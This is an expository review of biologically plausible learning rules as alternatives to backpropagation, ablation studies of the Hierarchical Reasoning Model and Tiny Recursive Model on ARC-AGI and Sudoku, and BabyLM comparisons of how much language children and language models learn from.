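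Spiking neurons are hard to train by backpropagation because their output jumps at the firing threshold and is flat everywhere else. The slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jump, so the chain rule gives no useful signal for adjusting the weights. Engineers who train spiking networks usually keep the spikes in the forward calculation and substitute the slope of a smooth curve in the backward one, a method called surrogate gradients. This makes training possible, but it still requires a backward sweep.

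Learning over time also requires information about past activity. Suppose a unit feeds its activity back to itself, so that h₂ = wh₁ and h₃ = wh₂. If w = 0.5 and h₁ = 4, the activities are 4, 2 and 1. The slope of h₃ with respect to w is h₂ + wh₁ = 4, so calculating it requires both earlier activities. Backpropagation through time stores the whole sequence of activities and works through it in reverse. There is no sign that brains keep such a complete record.

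For this one unit, though, a running total gives the same answer. At each step the synapse multiplies its old total by w and adds the previous activity, which gives 4 at the second step and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 at the third. Biologists call this kind of fading record an eligibility trace. E-prop, a method from Guillaume Bellec and colleagues (2020), combines such traces with an error signal sent to each neuron. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, it learned speech sounds and two Atari games and came closer to backpropagation through time without matching it. Eligibility traces therefore weaken the timing objection, but each neuron still needs a suitable error signal.

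### Sending errors back through other weights

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, replaces the w₂ used in the backward pass with a fixed random number b. The correction for w₂ stays the same, but the true slope for w₁ is replaced by error × b × x. With b = 1, this is −2 instead of −4. After one step, w₁ is 0.7 and w₂ is 2.1, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.17, a smaller drop than the true slope gives.

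With b = −1 the sign is wrong, so the first step lowers w₁ to 0.3 and the loss rises to 2.81. If training continues, w₁ soon turns negative. From then on the correct rule for w₂ lowers that weight too, and on the eighth step w₂ turns negative, matching the sign of b. After 12 steps, during which the loss reaches nearly 13, the weights are about −2.76 and −1.08 and the output is 2.997.

The forward weight has adapted to the feedback weight. *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022) describes this process, called alignment, as what makes learning possible in direct feedback alignment, a variant that sends the output error straight to every layer through separate random weights. Learning in this small example therefore does not need weight transport. It still needs signed errors on a separate pathway, and a large network has to align many weights at once.

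Other methods bring the feedback weights closer to the forward ones. Sign symmetry copies only the sign of each forward weight, which would have avoided the detour above. In the Kolen–Pollack method, both weights change by the same amount at every step, and both shrink slightly. If they start at 2 and −1 and shrink by 10 per cent a step, the gap between them falls from 3 to 2.7, then to 2.43, and so on towards zero. The shared change depends only on the hidden unit's activity and the error at the output, both available to a connection between those two units. A weight mirror adds noise to one layer and estimates the weights from how the next layer responds. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) used noise that the network already needed for ordinary calculations, and came within two percentage points of backpropagation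 on a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Target propagation sends hidden units a target activity instead of an error. In the example, an output of 3 requires h to be 1.5, so 1.5 becomes the hidden unit's target, and w₁ can be adjusted to move h towards it without a slope from the layer above. A real network has to learn how to compute targets from outputs, and the targets it computes are only approximate.

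### Letting the network settle

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation let the error change the units' activity. Both can use an "energy", which measures how far each unit is from the value that the layer below predicts for it:

E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂h)²

In predictive coding, training fixes y at the correct answer, 3, and lets h settle where the energy is lowest. The input predicts an h of 0.5, but an output of 3 requires an h of 1.5. It settles at 1.3, leaving an error of 0.8 at the hidden unit and 0.4 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end, which gives 0.8 for w₁ and 0.52 for w₂. Backpropagation would have given 4 and 1, so both methods raise both weights and raise w₁ more.

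Each weight change now uses only local quantities. Al Mubasher and Awad list predictive coding among the methods that remove weight transport, but the settling in this example uses w₂ in reverse. The output error of 0.4 acts on h with a strength of 2. A return connection could acquire that strength if it changed in step with w₂, as in the Kolen–Pollack method. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz proved in 2017 that predictive coding gives the same slopes as backpropagation under certain limiting conditions.

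Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle twice. In the free phase, nothing holds the output, so h settles at 0.5 and y at 1. In the second phase, a weak force of strength β pulls the output towards 3. With β = 0.1, the network settles at h = 0.77 and y = 1.67. For each weight, the method takes the difference between the energy's slopes in the two phases and divides it by β. This gives estimates of −2.67 for w₁ and −1.02 for w₂. With β = 0.01 they are −3.81 and −1.02, close to the true slopes of −4 and −1. Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proved that the match becomes exact as the force approaches zero. But a very weak force produces very small differences in activity, which a noisy brain might struggle to detect.

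Bartunov and colleagues doubted that a brain has time for this kind of settling, because it has to act in real time.

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 drops the backward sweep. It runs the network once on real data and once on false data, such as a picture of a seven with the label "four". Each layer adjusts its own weights to raise a score called goodness on the real data and lower it on the false data. If goodness is the square of a unit's activity, the hidden unit in the example scores 0.25, and the slope of that score with respect to w₁ is 2hx = 1. The calculation does not involve w₂, so an early layer gets no information about which features would help later layers.

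### How far the alternatives scale

Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They also used networks with small receptive fields but no weight sharing, because neurons cannot easily share weights. Even backpropagation performed worse than usual in these networks. Many of the methods did well on MNIST, but none could train a large network effectively on ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad put feedback alignment's accuracy on ImageNet at about a quarter of backpropagation's.

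Failure on a photograph benchmark may not count against a theory of the brain, because the networks tested lack the evolved structure and several kinds of plasticity that real brains have, and this might be why they fail. Bartunov and colleagues replied that people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolutionary past, so the brain presumably has a powerful general-purpose way of learning. A theory of that method should be able to show comparable power. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't set a score that a theory must reach on ImageNet.

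Later methods have done much better. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures for which a network's first guess was right. The 2026 figures come from *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* by Lin, Fan and colleagues, and the others come from Al Mubasher and Awad's survey.

| Method | Network | Alternative | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mirror (2019) | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
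| Product feedback alignment (2024) | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (2026) | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (2026) | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Plain direct feedback alignment (2026 test) | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Plain direct feedback alignment (2026 test) | ViT-Tiny | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| Forward-forward (2025) | its own design | 26.2% | 76.2% (ResNet-50) |

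The methods at the top of the table restore some form of agreement between forward and feedback weights, so they compute nearly the same thing as backpropagation and come closest to its performance. With the weight mirror, a network performs almost as well without direct weight transport, but it still sends detailed errors backwards layer by layer.

Lin and colleagues attach a small helper network to each block of layers and use the helper's slopes to translate the output error for that block. On ImageNet they divided the main network into only three blocks and used backpropagation inside each one. Some of the method's success comes from this backpropagation within blocks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, ResNet-32 scored 55.4 per cent with four blocks and 50.5 per cent when every layer was separate, compared with 68.0 per cent for backpropagation through the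 whole network.

More local rules have so far succeeded only on easier problems. Dendritic Localized Learning (2025) trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on CIFAR and small parts of ImageNet with competitive results. Predictive coding has come close to backpropagation in networks of about 15 layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports stable training in networks of more than a hundred layers, but only on simple classification tasks, and leaves open whether predictive coding can train a standard transformer.

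Adding further biological constraints can make results worse. In *Diffusing Blame*, Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) required every unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory, a rule biologists call Dale's principle. Their network scored 96.7 per cent on MNIST but only 61.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, where direct feedback alignment without the constraint scored 69.1 per cent. Results were mixed for controlling simulated bodies. Their method beat backpropagation at making a two-legged "cheetah" run, with an average score of 5,494 against 3,520, but had a lower average than backpropagation on a humanoid.

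All of these networks are small by current standards. ViT-Tiny has about 6 million parameters in its usual form, and ResNet-50 has about 26 million. For language, *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* describes training transformers of 60 million to 500 million parameters with direct feedback alignment on 30 billion tokens. Qwen3-8B has 16 times as many parameters as the largest of these transformers and was trained on 1,200 times as much text. Al Mubasher and Awad, whose search ran to June 2026, found no strictly local learning rule that matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet task or in a large language model with comparable training compute. They wrote that such a result would overturn their conclusion about scale.

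### Could the brain approximate gradients by other means?

In their 2020 review *Backpropagation and the Brain*, Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues accepted that the brain is unlikely to run backpropagation as a computer does. They argued that it could still approximate the same gradients, which measure how much the error changes as each connection's strength changes. Feedback connections would change the neurons' activity, and the difference between activity with and without that feedback would determine how each synapse changes. Equilibrium propagation is one way to do this.

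The approximation would not need to be very accurate. A small enough step lowers the loss whenever its direction is less than 90 degrees from the steepest way down. This is why feedback alignment worked immediately with b = 1, even though the slope for w₁ was only half its true size. The objections above are therefore strong evidence against exact backpropagation, but much weaker evidence against the idea that brains follow an approximate gradient.

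Recent theories place the missing signal in the dendrites. In a neuron with only one voltage, ordinary activity and an error would mix. A neuron with compartments can keep them apart. Von Hünerbein and colleagues describe a model by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn (2014) in which a dendrite predicts how strongly the cell body will fire:

change in weight ∝ (firing of the cell body − firing the dendrite predicts) × firing of the incoming neuron

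Suppose the dendrite predicts 10 spikes a second, and a teaching signal drives the cell body to 15. Active synapses on the dendrite then grow stronger until the prediction also reaches 15, when learning stops. Both terms in the brackets exist inside one cell, so no separate signal has to carry the size of the error to the synapse. The teaching signal in this model comes from outside the network. The model explains how a neuron could use a target, but not how a neuron many steps from the output would receive the right one. In other models from the same review, higher areas send errors down to a separate dendritic compartment.

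Von Hünerbein and colleagues go further and call dendritic compartments necessary for powerful learning that is fully local and has no separate phases. Working models can show that dendrites are enough for some kind of learning, but it is harder to show that they are necessary. Predictive coding, for instance, can keep its errors in separate neurons instead of dendrites.

Experiments support several of the ingredients. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite recordings from freely moving animals in which spikes were several times more frequent in the dendrites than at the cell body, so the two can carry different signals. Other experiments found that inhibition near the cell body can suppress firing there while leaving the dendrites fairly active, and that the voltage at a synapse helps determine whether the synapse strengthens or weakens.

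Brains also have circuits that could control when dendrites learn. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) describes three classes of inhibitory neuron, including somatostatin cells, which damp the dendrites of excitatory neurons, and VIP cells, which inhibit the somatostatin cells and respond to reward and attention. When something important happens, VIP cells can therefore release the dendrites from inhibition and allow their synapses to change.

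None of this establishes that dendrites carry gradients, because a circuit that permits learning at the right moment could work with many different learning rules. To settle the question, researchers would need to find a signal that differs between neurons according to how much each contributed to an error, and that changes their synapses accordingly. Etter writes that it is still unclear how small circuits compute local errors, and that the brain's exact learning rule is unknown.

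As an indirect test, Lin and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a decision task and compared their activity with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. At high accuracy, networks trained with their feedback method resembled the recordings more closely than networks trained with backpropagation through time. The comparison used one set of recordings and averaged three training runs. Different learning rules can also produce similar activity, so the result gives only slight support to any particular rule.

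The brain may not follow a gradient at all. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) trained a recurrent network without computing or approximating one. The network's activity settled in response to both the input and the correct answer, and the training rule then strengthened the state it had reached. The network learned a harder version of the MNIST digits. This task is too small to show whether the approach would be powerful enough for a brain, but the result shows that gradients are not the only way to train several layers.

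### Why training has changed less than the networks

Memory, continuous time and spikes have returned to network designs, but training methods have changed less. Al Mubasher and Awad sorted 32 combinations of network design and learning method. The designs fell into five quite different groups, but 16 combinations used exact gradients of an overall loss and another seven used approximate or indirect gradients. Six used local plasticity, and the remaining three learned by lowering an energy or using layer-by-layer scores. Al Mubasher and Awad call this contrast between varied designs and similar training methods the "forward-backward disconnect".

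The 32 were chosen as representative examples, so the counts do not measure how common each method is in practice. If anything, they overstate the use of alternatives to backpropagation, because the survey set out to cover them. The evidence about scale matters more, and it also indicates that the largest systems depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it.

Backpropagation is favoured over more brain-like methods partly because it suits current hardware. Sara Hooker uses the phrase "the hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the machines available at the time. Graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units multiply large tables of numbers very quickly, and backpropagation consists mostly of such multiplications. Methods based on scattered spikes, or on separate updates at each synapse, leave much of that capacity idle. In tests that Al Mubasher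 and Awad cite, predictive coding needed about a hundred times as much compute as backpropagation in the limit where the two methods match.

Some alternatives would run faster than backpropagation but be less accurate. Lin and colleagues estimated that the backward step in ResNet-32 takes 3.45 milliseconds with backpropagation and 0.24 with direct feedback alignment, provided that the network's blocks can update in parallel. In their four-block test on CIFAR-10, direct feedback alignment scored 73 per cent, against 92 for backpropagation. Random feedback also suits some unusual hardware. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used it to train a language transformer with an optical device that multiplies by the random weights by scattering light.

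Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of neurons, are a more direct test of the hardware explanation. They keep memory next to the processing circuits and handle sparse spikes efficiently. Some, including Intel's Loihi, can change their connections on the chip, but only by local rules. Al Mubasher and Awad report that engineers therefore usually train large spiking networks on graphics processors with surrogate gradients, then move them to the neuromorphic chip. One spiking transformer with 65 million parameters reached 85.65 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after this kind of training. A network can therefore communicate in spikes and run on brain-inspired hardware even if it learned entirely through backpropagation.

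## Testing designs described as brain-inspired

A network that learns by backpropagation can still borrow other features from the brain. Researchers test whether a borrowed feature helps by running an ablation, in which they remove or replace the feature, retrain the network and compare the scores. Several groups have run ablations on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025.

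Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that their model, HRM, scored 40.3 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5 per cent. They attributed this score to a structure inspired by the cortex. HRM has 27 million parameters, about one three-hundredth as many as Qwen3-8B.

### ARC-AGI and the two-speed design

ARC-AGI consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. Each task shows two or three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with blue. The solver has two attempts, and every square must be right. Because the rules differ between tasks, knowing the answer to one is little help with the next. The first version dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks that often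 combine several rules.

HRM works on a puzzle with two small transformers, a fast module L and a slow module H. Each keeps a state, which is a table of numbers that it updates as it goes:

fast state ← L(fast state, slow state, puzzle), at every step

slow state ← H(slow state, fast state), after every second step

One pass contains two of these cycles, so it uses L four times and H twice. The network then reads an answer from the slow state. It can carry both states into another pass to improve the answer, up to 16 passes in total. Each module has four layers, so the full process is equivalent to a network 384 layers deep (6 module uses per pass × 16 passes × 4 layers).

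Wang and colleagues designed HRM to run at two speeds because a network that feeds its state back into itself tends to settle quickly, after which further steps change almost nothing. Each update of HRM's slow state gives the fast module a new context and restarts its work. They modelled this on the cortex, where higher areas combine information over longer periods than lower ones.

Wang and colleagues also give biological reasons for other parts of the design. They compare the repeated passes to feedback loops in the brain, and they liken the mechanism that determines when the model stops to the switch between automatic and deliberate thinking. HRM's learning rule sends errors back only through the last step of each module, which they consider more plausible for a brain than backpropagation through time. Several parts of HRM could therefore be called brain-inspired, and they fared very differently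 when researchers tested them.

### Removing the hierarchy

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first tested HRM on 100 tasks that are not available online. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32 per cent of them, compared with a claimed 41 per cent on public tasks. The drop was at the high end of normal variation, but ARC Prize would have expected a score of about 10 per cent or less if HRM had merely overfitted the public tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 per cent, which ARC Prize did not regard as meaningful progress.

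ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. The two performed equally well with a single pass. HRM did better with more passes, but it also used more compute than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead.

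The repeated passes made a much larger difference. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues credited the hierarchy with so much in the original paper. They compared HRM with a transformer that scored about half as well, but they introduced the two modules and the stopping mechanism together, so their comparison could not separate the effects.

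Much of the benefit of repeated passes came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass at test time. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) describes a similar result for one of HRM's successors, which reached nearly all of its final accuracy after its first step of recursion. On Sudoku, by contrast, a network often keeps correcting its answer over many passes.

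ARC Prize also found that training on one task did little to help HRM with others. Its training set contained 960 tasks, including the example pairs (but not the answers) from the 400 tasks on which it would later be tested. HRM still scored 31 per cent after training on those 400 alone. When it solves a test grid, it receives only the grid and a label identifying the task, not the task's examples. It therefore has to store each task's rule in its weights beforehand, and it cannot attempt a task whose label it has never seen.

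Two months later, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. The simpler network did as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also pointed out that the supposedly brain-like learning rule closely resembles how engineers train diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

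Evidence also suggests that the modules do not keep to the roles of planner and worker. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, interfered with HRM's states while it was solving puzzles. On Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Freezing it early lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. In mazes, the unfinished path was mainly in the fast state. Replacing that state with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 per cent from the fourth step onwards, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final output.

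### A smaller model without the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological rationale. She interprets HRM's slow state as its current answer and its fast state as its working notes. Her paper *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in which one two-layer network updates both states. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3 and 5.0 per cent for HRM. The paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

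Jolicoeur-Martineau tested individual choices on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus on which HRM had solved 55.0 per cent.

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| As published, with one network and two states | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's one-step learning rule | 56.5% |

The learning rule that Wang and colleagues had defended as more brain-like lowered the score most, by 31 points compared with sending errors back through a full cycle. Using separate networks also lowered the score, as did merging the two states into one. TRM therefore uses a single network and drops the biological explanation, but it keeps both states and still updates its answer less often than its intermediate reasoning.

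The result for separate networks does not hold for every kind of problem. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared one shared module with two separate ones, with equal parameter counts. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and Conway's Game of Life, and there was almost no difference on arithmetic. Both versions kept a fast and a slow state, so the comparison did not test whether different speeds help.

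### Where different speeds helped

The best evidence for different speeds comes from an attempt to simplify TRM further. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, used one network and one state, but made some numbers in the state change more slowly than others. Each number s follows the rule

s ← (1 − a)s + a × new output

With a = 1, the number is replaced completely at every step. With a = 1/7, 1 per cent of its old value remains after 30 steps, and with a = 1/49, 54 per cent remains. This decay is essentially the leak in the integrate-and-fire neuron, without the spike. The network computes its answer from only the slower-changing half of the numbers.

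On Sudoku-Extreme, the network scored 55.0 per cent when every number changed completely at each step. A single slower rate of 1/7 raised this to 81.9 per cent, and a range of rates from 1 to 1/49 raised it to 91.2 per cent. Using a range instead of the single slower rate therefore added about nine points. Each score is the average of only two training runs, but every run with the full range beat every run with a single rate.

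Glass and colleagues explain the gain as protection against overfitting. Without any averaging, the network solved more than 99 per cent of its training puzzles but little more than half of the new ones. Numbers that change slowly make it harder for a passing guess to affect the answer. This explanation does not require slow planning and fast execution, although it is compatible with the idea that the brain benefits from working at several speeds. Engineers had built recurrent networks with several timescales well before HRM.

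### A two-speed language model

Sapient Intelligence later applied the design to language. In *HRM-Text* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion unique tokens, with a budget of $1,500. It was competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters trained with an estimated 96 to 432 times as much compute.

The model differed from those competitors in more than its structure. It trained only on instructions paired with responses, and the loss counted only errors in the response. It could also use two-way attention within an instruction, so that earlier words could draw on later ones. Wang and colleagues also tested these changes on an ordinary transformer, with equal training compute. The table gives the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

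| Training method | Transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predict instruction and response | 40.55% | 43.68% |
| Predict response only | 47.72% | 50.60% |
| Response only, with two-way attention | 53.15% | 60.73% |

HRM, the biologically inspired design, did better in every row of the ablation. How much of the improvement is attributed to it depends on which change is made first. If the training changes are made first, they add 12.6 points and HRM adds another 7.6. If HRM is introduced first, it adds 3.1 points and the training changes add 17.1. Wang and colleagues also tried larger transformers and other looped designs at roughly the same compute. The best of these scored 56.67 per cent, which reduces HRM's lead to about four points.

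Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, found a much larger effect from using different speeds. A language model that looped through a fast and a slow module reached a loss of 4.18, while one that repeated a single block stayed near 7.6 in five runs. A loss of 7.6 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 0.05 per cent, so the single-speed model may have failed to train properly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, looped transformers generally did better than ordinary ones of the same size. Han's two-speed model also had a loss 0.20 higher than an ordinary transformer's when both used the same training settings.

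Spiking language models need a different kind of test, because spikes are mainly meant to save energy. The spiking transformer's ImageNet score shows that a network with spikes can be accurate, but not what the spikes contribute. To measure their contribution, researchers would need to train matching language models with and without spikes, compare the losses, and measure the electricity each model uses on suitable hardware. Counting the zeros in a spiking network's activity isn't enough, since an ordinary processor may carry out the multiplications by zero anyway.

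### What an ablation cannot show

Ablations can show whether a feature improves a finished system, but not how its designers came up with it. Thinking about the brain may have led Wang and colleagues to combine repeated passes with corrections after each one. If so, biology contributed both to their model and to TRM, which began as a simplification of it, even if the slow module did not help. But the idea did not have to come from biology. ARC Prize notes that the earlier Universal Transformer already had a refinement loop and a way of deciding when to stop.

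The ablations showed that the repeated passes worked very well, but gave less support to the more specific claims about a slow planner and a local learning rule. The success of the repeated passes supports the comparison with the brain only if any feedback loop counts as brain-inspired. Loops are common throughout computing, and a program is not brain-like just because it improves a guess until it is good enough.

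HRM also illustrates how a network can resemble a brain in a way that contributes little to its performance. Wang and colleagues measured each module's participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. After training, the ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. They compared this threefold difference with a 2.25-fold difference between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained HRM showed almost no difference, so the pattern came from learning, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was only correlational. Ge and colleagues' version performed just as well without a separate slow module, so it could not have relied on this pattern.

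### Small puzzle solvers and large general models

Large models have since overtaken HRM on ARC-AGI-1, its best-known benchmark. In July 2026 ARC Prize published a verified score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached 98 per cent at $0.52 per task, while HRM scored 32 per cent at $1.48 per task. The highest score among the small models described here is 59.5 per cent on public tasks, from Shakhvalieva and colleagues' 13.6-million-parameter network.

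The prices cover different work. HRM's includes training, which took place in the same run, while Gemini's covers only the use of a model that Google had already trained at great expense. The small models are also specialists. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network could not have answered a question in English, but it solved 98.4 per cent of the Sudokus in their tests. Qwen3.6-27B, a general model about 2,000 times its size, solved none of them and scored 36.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, though it had not been trained specifically for these puzzles.

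The two approaches can also work together. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition combined components based on TRM with a larger model that continued training on the test puzzles' examples. The entry scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per task.

HRM's training set was tiny compared with a language model's, but larger than "only 1,000 examples" suggests. For ARC-AGI, Wang and colleagues created up to 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. ARC Prize found that 300 variants worked nearly as well, and that 30 came within four per cent of the best result. A person can usually work out the rule from the two or three original example pairs.

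## How much data and computation people and models learn from

People also need far less data than networks do to learn a language. The usual estimate of how much a child hears comes from *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (Gilkerson et al., 2017), for which young children wore small recorders at home and software counted the adult words around them. From this work, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) takes a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That makes 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million.

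Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are shorter than words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) used corpora in which 10 million words made roughly 13 million tokens. At that rate, Llama 3's training text contained about 11.5 trillion words, or 115,000 times the child's 100 million.

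Researchers often estimate that language models learn from 1,000 to 10,000 times as much language as a child does. That fits models trained on 100 billion to a trillion words, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, but it is too low for recent models. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) puts the factor at 100,000 to a million. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 277,000 times what a child learns from.

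The figure for children is uncertain too. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of speech addressed to a child can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups, and Gilkerson's recordings do not cover what older children read. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites about 50 million words by the age of five, which is more than a child would hear even at 7 million a year. But even if children heard ten times the BabyLM budget, Llama 3 would still have had more than 10,000 times as much text.

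### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, researchers have run an annual competition, the BabyLM Challenge, to test how well language models perform when trained on about as many words as a child encounters. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million. In the first year, entrants in both tracks had to use the organisers' mixture of conversations, film subtitles, children's books and Wikipedia. Since 2024 they have been able to choose their own text within the limit.

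The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail, like "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge and the understanding of short texts. In 2025 the organisers added measures of how closely models resemble people, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists such measures among the 2026 tests. One checks whether people read more slowly at words that a model gave a low probability. Another compares the order in which models and children learn words.

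The best entries of 2023 were versions of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. The winning version let each layer draw on the outputs of all the layers before it. It outscored Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. But the tests suited small models, because entrants could train their models further on each of the text-understanding tasks, and a model could do well without being able to write a usable paragraph.

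GPT-BERT, which learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one, won in 2024. Mueller and colleagues also found a strong relationship between training FLOP and average score. Entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked, and more passes gave better results, so groups with more compute had an advantage. The organisers also thought a child was unlikely to hear the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times. For 2025 they therefore capped total exposure, counting repeats, at 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in the other tracks, but they set no limit on FLOP.

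Curriculum learning was the most popular approach in the 2025 BabyLM Challenge. It presents the training text in a planned order, often from simple to complex, much as adults speak more simply to younger children. It was also popular in 2023, with little success. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best results again came from changes to the architecture or the training objective. The Strict-Small prize for language tasks went to a model that concentrated on hidden words it was still getting wrong, and the Strict prize to a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with many of its words missing. Bazin and colleagues point out that both methods amount to a kind of curriculum, but the order comes from the model's own errors rather than from studies of children.

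The winning entries did little or no better than the previous year's design, GPT-BERT. The organisers had retrained several versions of it under the new rules as a baseline. On language tasks in the Strict track, the best of these scored 63.0 and the winning entry scored 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline.

With exposure capped, Charpentier and colleagues found that training FLOP correlated positively with average score only in the Interaction track, where entrants' models received feedback from a larger model. They found no strong relationship in the Strict or Strict-Small tracks. This is weak evidence that compute had stopped mattering, because the cap removed the main way entrants could use more of it. It does suggest that differences in method mattered more once everyone had the same limit on exposure.

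Bazin and colleagues reviewed the best-known studies and found that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level on any test of syntax. GPT-BERT came closest on BLiMP, scoring 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score roughly 90 per cent. Models did much worse on constructions that children master despite seldom hearing them. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 65 per cent on a test of these constructions after training on 10 million words. It was hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

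Training on text closer to what children hear made no consistent difference either. In one comparison, GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether it trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. They add that most of the models trained on their text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once.

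The organisers have not yet published findings for 2026 and have scheduled the workshop for late October. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their model ranked first in the new multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They trained it partly on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. The larger model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so the small one may have benefited from data not counted in its own total.

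### What individual children hear and see

BabyLM's corpora combine many sources into a mixture that no child has heard. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged 6 to 36 months, had worn cameras at home. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to about 725,000 tokens per family and totalled 2.8 million.

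The models' grammar improved with more data. On a test where guessing scores 50 per cent, GPT-2 averaged 55.2 per cent when trained on data from one family and scored 67.1 per cent when trained on data from all 20. Knowledge of the world hardly improved, and scores stayed within one percentage point of chance. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversation at home may contain too little about the wider world, and that books and outings may supply the rest. The models learned faster from simulated conversations written by GPT-4, perhaps because these were more varied.

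Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families also had different scores. The best predictors of these scores were a mix of features, including how varied the sentence patterns were and how much of the speech came from the child. The differences between families should be interpreted with caution, because repeated training runs on the same data often differed by as much. Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the age at which children learn particular words, but the probabilities their models gave to words predicted it no better than a count of how often each word occurred.

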